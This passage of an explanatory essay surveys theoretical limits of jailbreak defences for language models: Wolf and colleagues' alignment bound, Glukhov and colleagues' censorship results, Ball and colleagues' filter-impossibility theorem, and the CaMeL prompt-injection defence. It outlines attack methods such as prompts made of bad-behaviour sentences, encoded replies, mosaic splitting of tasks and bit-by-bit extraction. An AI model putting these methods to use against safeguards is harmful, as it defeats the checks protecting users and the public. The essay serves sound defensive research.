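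Smoothing would also need noise that makes all members of the set look alike, and a formula for how much their altered copies overlap. Masking can't do this. If an English request and its Welsh translation were each 20 tokens long and shared no tokens, a masking probability of 0.25 would make their copies overlap about once in a trillion times. Paraphrases might overlap more, but nobody can calculate by how much.

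A developer can cover parts of the set by listing them. For instance, if the system decodes base64 before it runs the filter, an encoded request gets the same verdict as the plain one, without added noise. The same approach works for a fixed table of synonyms. Listing doesn't protect against an encoding or phrase that isn't on the list, and attackers can invent new ones.

### Behaviour that training makes rare

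If the attacker may write a prompt of any length, one can ask whether a working jailbreak must exist. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that it must for a certain kind of model. They treat the model's probabilities $P$ as a mixture of a badly behaved part and a well-behaved one:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha) P_+$$

Safety training makes the weight $\alpha$ small but not zero. A prompt then changes the weights in the way that evidence changes the odds of a hypothesis. If the prompt consists of sentences typical of the bad part, and each one is on average $e^{\beta}$ times as likely under that part as under the good one, the odds after $n$ sentences are roughly

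$$\frac{\text{weight of the bad part}}{\text{weight of the good part}} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, e^{\beta n}$$

Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 in 66 million and $\beta$ is 5, which are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimate for Llama models. Each sentence multiplies the odds by about 148. After three sentences the odds are still 20 to 1 in favour of good behaviour, and after four they are 7 to 1 against it. The theorem gives a sufficient length of

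$$n = \frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is how close the model's average behaviour has to come to that of the bad part. Making the behaviour a million times rarer would lengthen the prompt by fewer than three sentences.

Wolf and colleagues extend the result to some common defences. If the developer puts protective text before the attacker's prompt, the prompt has to grow in proportion to the length of that text. If the system generates many replies and returns the best-behaved one, the prompt length required grows only with the logarithm of the number of replies. In a conversation, the model's refusals count as evidence for the good part, so the attacker has to write more to overcome them.

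Wolf and colleagues' experiments fit the theory but don't test it on jailbreaks. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to show an undesired trait, such as disagreeableness, then prompted the original model with sentences from this copy. The original took on the trait after about three sentences, and a protective text delayed this by about one sentence. The estimated $\beta$ was about five times as large for the safety-trained model as for the base model. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out.

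The theorem's main weakness is its assumption that the model contains a bad part that behaves badly on average after every possible prompt and stays distinguishable from the good part however long the text becomes. A model gives some probability to every text, but that doesn't guarantee it contains such a part. The theorem also leaves out any filter around the model, and a filter might easily detect a prompt made of sentences that show bad behaviour.

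Wolf and colleagues point to two ways around their result. One is to limit prompt length, though a limit of three or four sentences would make most chatbots useless. The other is to control the model's internal state while it writes, since the theorem assumes that only the prompt can change a trained model's behaviour. Completely removing the bad part of the model's behaviour would also work, but there is no known way to verify that training has done this.

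### Judging text by what it means

Filters also have limits. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) begins with prompts and replies that contain computer programs. Rice's theorem, proved in 1953, says that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. So no filter can always tell correctly whether a program is malicious.

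Rice's theorem is less damaging to filters than it sounds. It applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory, as Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge. A filter can also reject every program it can't verify. It will then reject some harmless programs, but the theorem doesn't determine how many.

Their second result applies to texts of limited length. It assumes that the model can recode its reply by any reversible rule the user specifies, that the user can undo the recoding, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is also forbidden. Under these assumptions, a filter that sees only the reply must allow every reply or none. For example, for any forbidden text, some reversible rule turns it into a given carrot cake recipe. Without the user's rule, the filter can't determine whether the recipe is the forbidden text in code.

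The argument is valid, but a user who knew a rule that turns one particular forbidden text into one particular recipe would already have the forbidden text. A real attacker has to choose a code without knowing the reply. A simple cipher makes the reply look like gibberish, which a filter can block. Codes that produce ordinary-looking text are harder to block, and code words did get past Anthropic's 2025 response classifier. Glukhov and colleagues note that the impossibility result doesn't apply to a filter that checks the prompt and the reply together, because the prompt contains the instructions for the code. Anthropic's later exchange classifier checks both.

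Reading both doesn't help if no single conversation contains anything harmful. In what Glukhov and colleagues call a mosaic prompt, the user divides a forbidden task into parts with ordinary uses, asks for each in a separate conversation, and then combines the results. For example, malicious software may consist of functions that each appear in legitimate programs. A certificate for each prompt would be irrelevant because none is an altered version of a harmful request.

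In the extreme case, a system can give only two replies, such as "yes" and "no", and the user asks for a forbidden text one binary digit at a time. A 300-token reply from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would take about 4,500 questions. The model would also have to work out the forbidden text reliably, and the prompt filter would have to let the questions through.

Splitting a task is practical only for someone who knows how the parts fit together, so it helps experts more than beginners. A user who could assemble a text from single letters would learn nothing from a chatbot that supplied the letters. A company can make splitting harder by looking for patterns across an account's conversations, but people can use several accounts or several companies' models.

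### Filters that do less work than the model

A company wants its filter to cost much less to run than the model behind it. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this gap can be fatal. Take any source of varied, innocent prompts. Their main theorem states that there is a language model and a source of adversarial prompts, about as fast as the innocent one, such that

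- the adversarial prompts can make the model produce harmful output, and
- no prompt filter that runs much faster than the model can tell them from the innocent prompts.

The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are quick to create but take at least a set amount of computing time to solve. Cryptographers have proposed a specific way to build them, based on a calculation they believe has no shortcut.

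The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that any model in use is like it. Ball and colleagues concede that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that security flaws have looked contrived before. They cite a weakness in Ethereum programs that thieves used in 2016 to steal more than $60 million. That is a good reason to distrust a claim that prompt filters are secure in principle, but it gives no estimate of how often a given filter will fail.

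A filter that reads the reply might still work, since harmful instructions have to be readable to be useful. Ball and colleagues prove separately that an output filter can fail even with more computing time than the model. But they also choose the standard of harm in that proof, and the filter has no direct access to it. That could apply to a business plan whose damage appears only years later, but not to a request for weapon instructions, where an expert can recognise a harmful answer by reading it.

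Both theorems concern filters outside the model, so they neither rule out a probe of the model's internal state, like the one in Anthropic's 2026 system, nor show that such a probe works. A developer could also run a filter as powerful as the model, but Ball and colleagues ask how to make sure the filter itself is safe.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) also proves a theorem about wrappers, which process a prompt before the model receives it. No wrapper can eliminate all failures if it is continuous, meaning that similar prompts lead to similar results, and also preserves the model's usefulness. If prompts lie along a line from safe to unsafe, a continuous wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave a prompt right at the border unchanged. The simplest way around this is to give up continuity. A filter that passes some prompts and blocks others does so, but it treats some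 very similar prompts in opposite ways.

### Guaranteeing actions instead of text

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat harmful output as a computer security problem and use tools such as access control, which limits what each user or program may do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, applies this idea to defend AI agents against prompt injection.

Suppose a user asks an agent to send some meeting notes to a colleague whose address is in an email. One language model is given only the user's request and turns it into a short program that finds the address, opens the notes and sends them. A second model reads the email and extracts the address but can't take actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security policy before every action. If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward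 the whole mailbox, that instruction can't add a step to the program, however long or cleverly worded it is. The instruction might still make the second model return the wrong address, and then the policy has to stop the notes from going there.

This guarantee doesn't depend on recognising malicious text, so the limits on detectors don't apply. But it assumes that the user is honest and the policy is correct. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the harm comes from what the answer says. A policy that stops an agent from ordering a dangerous chemical won't stop it from explaining how to make one if the agent is allowed to answer questions at all.
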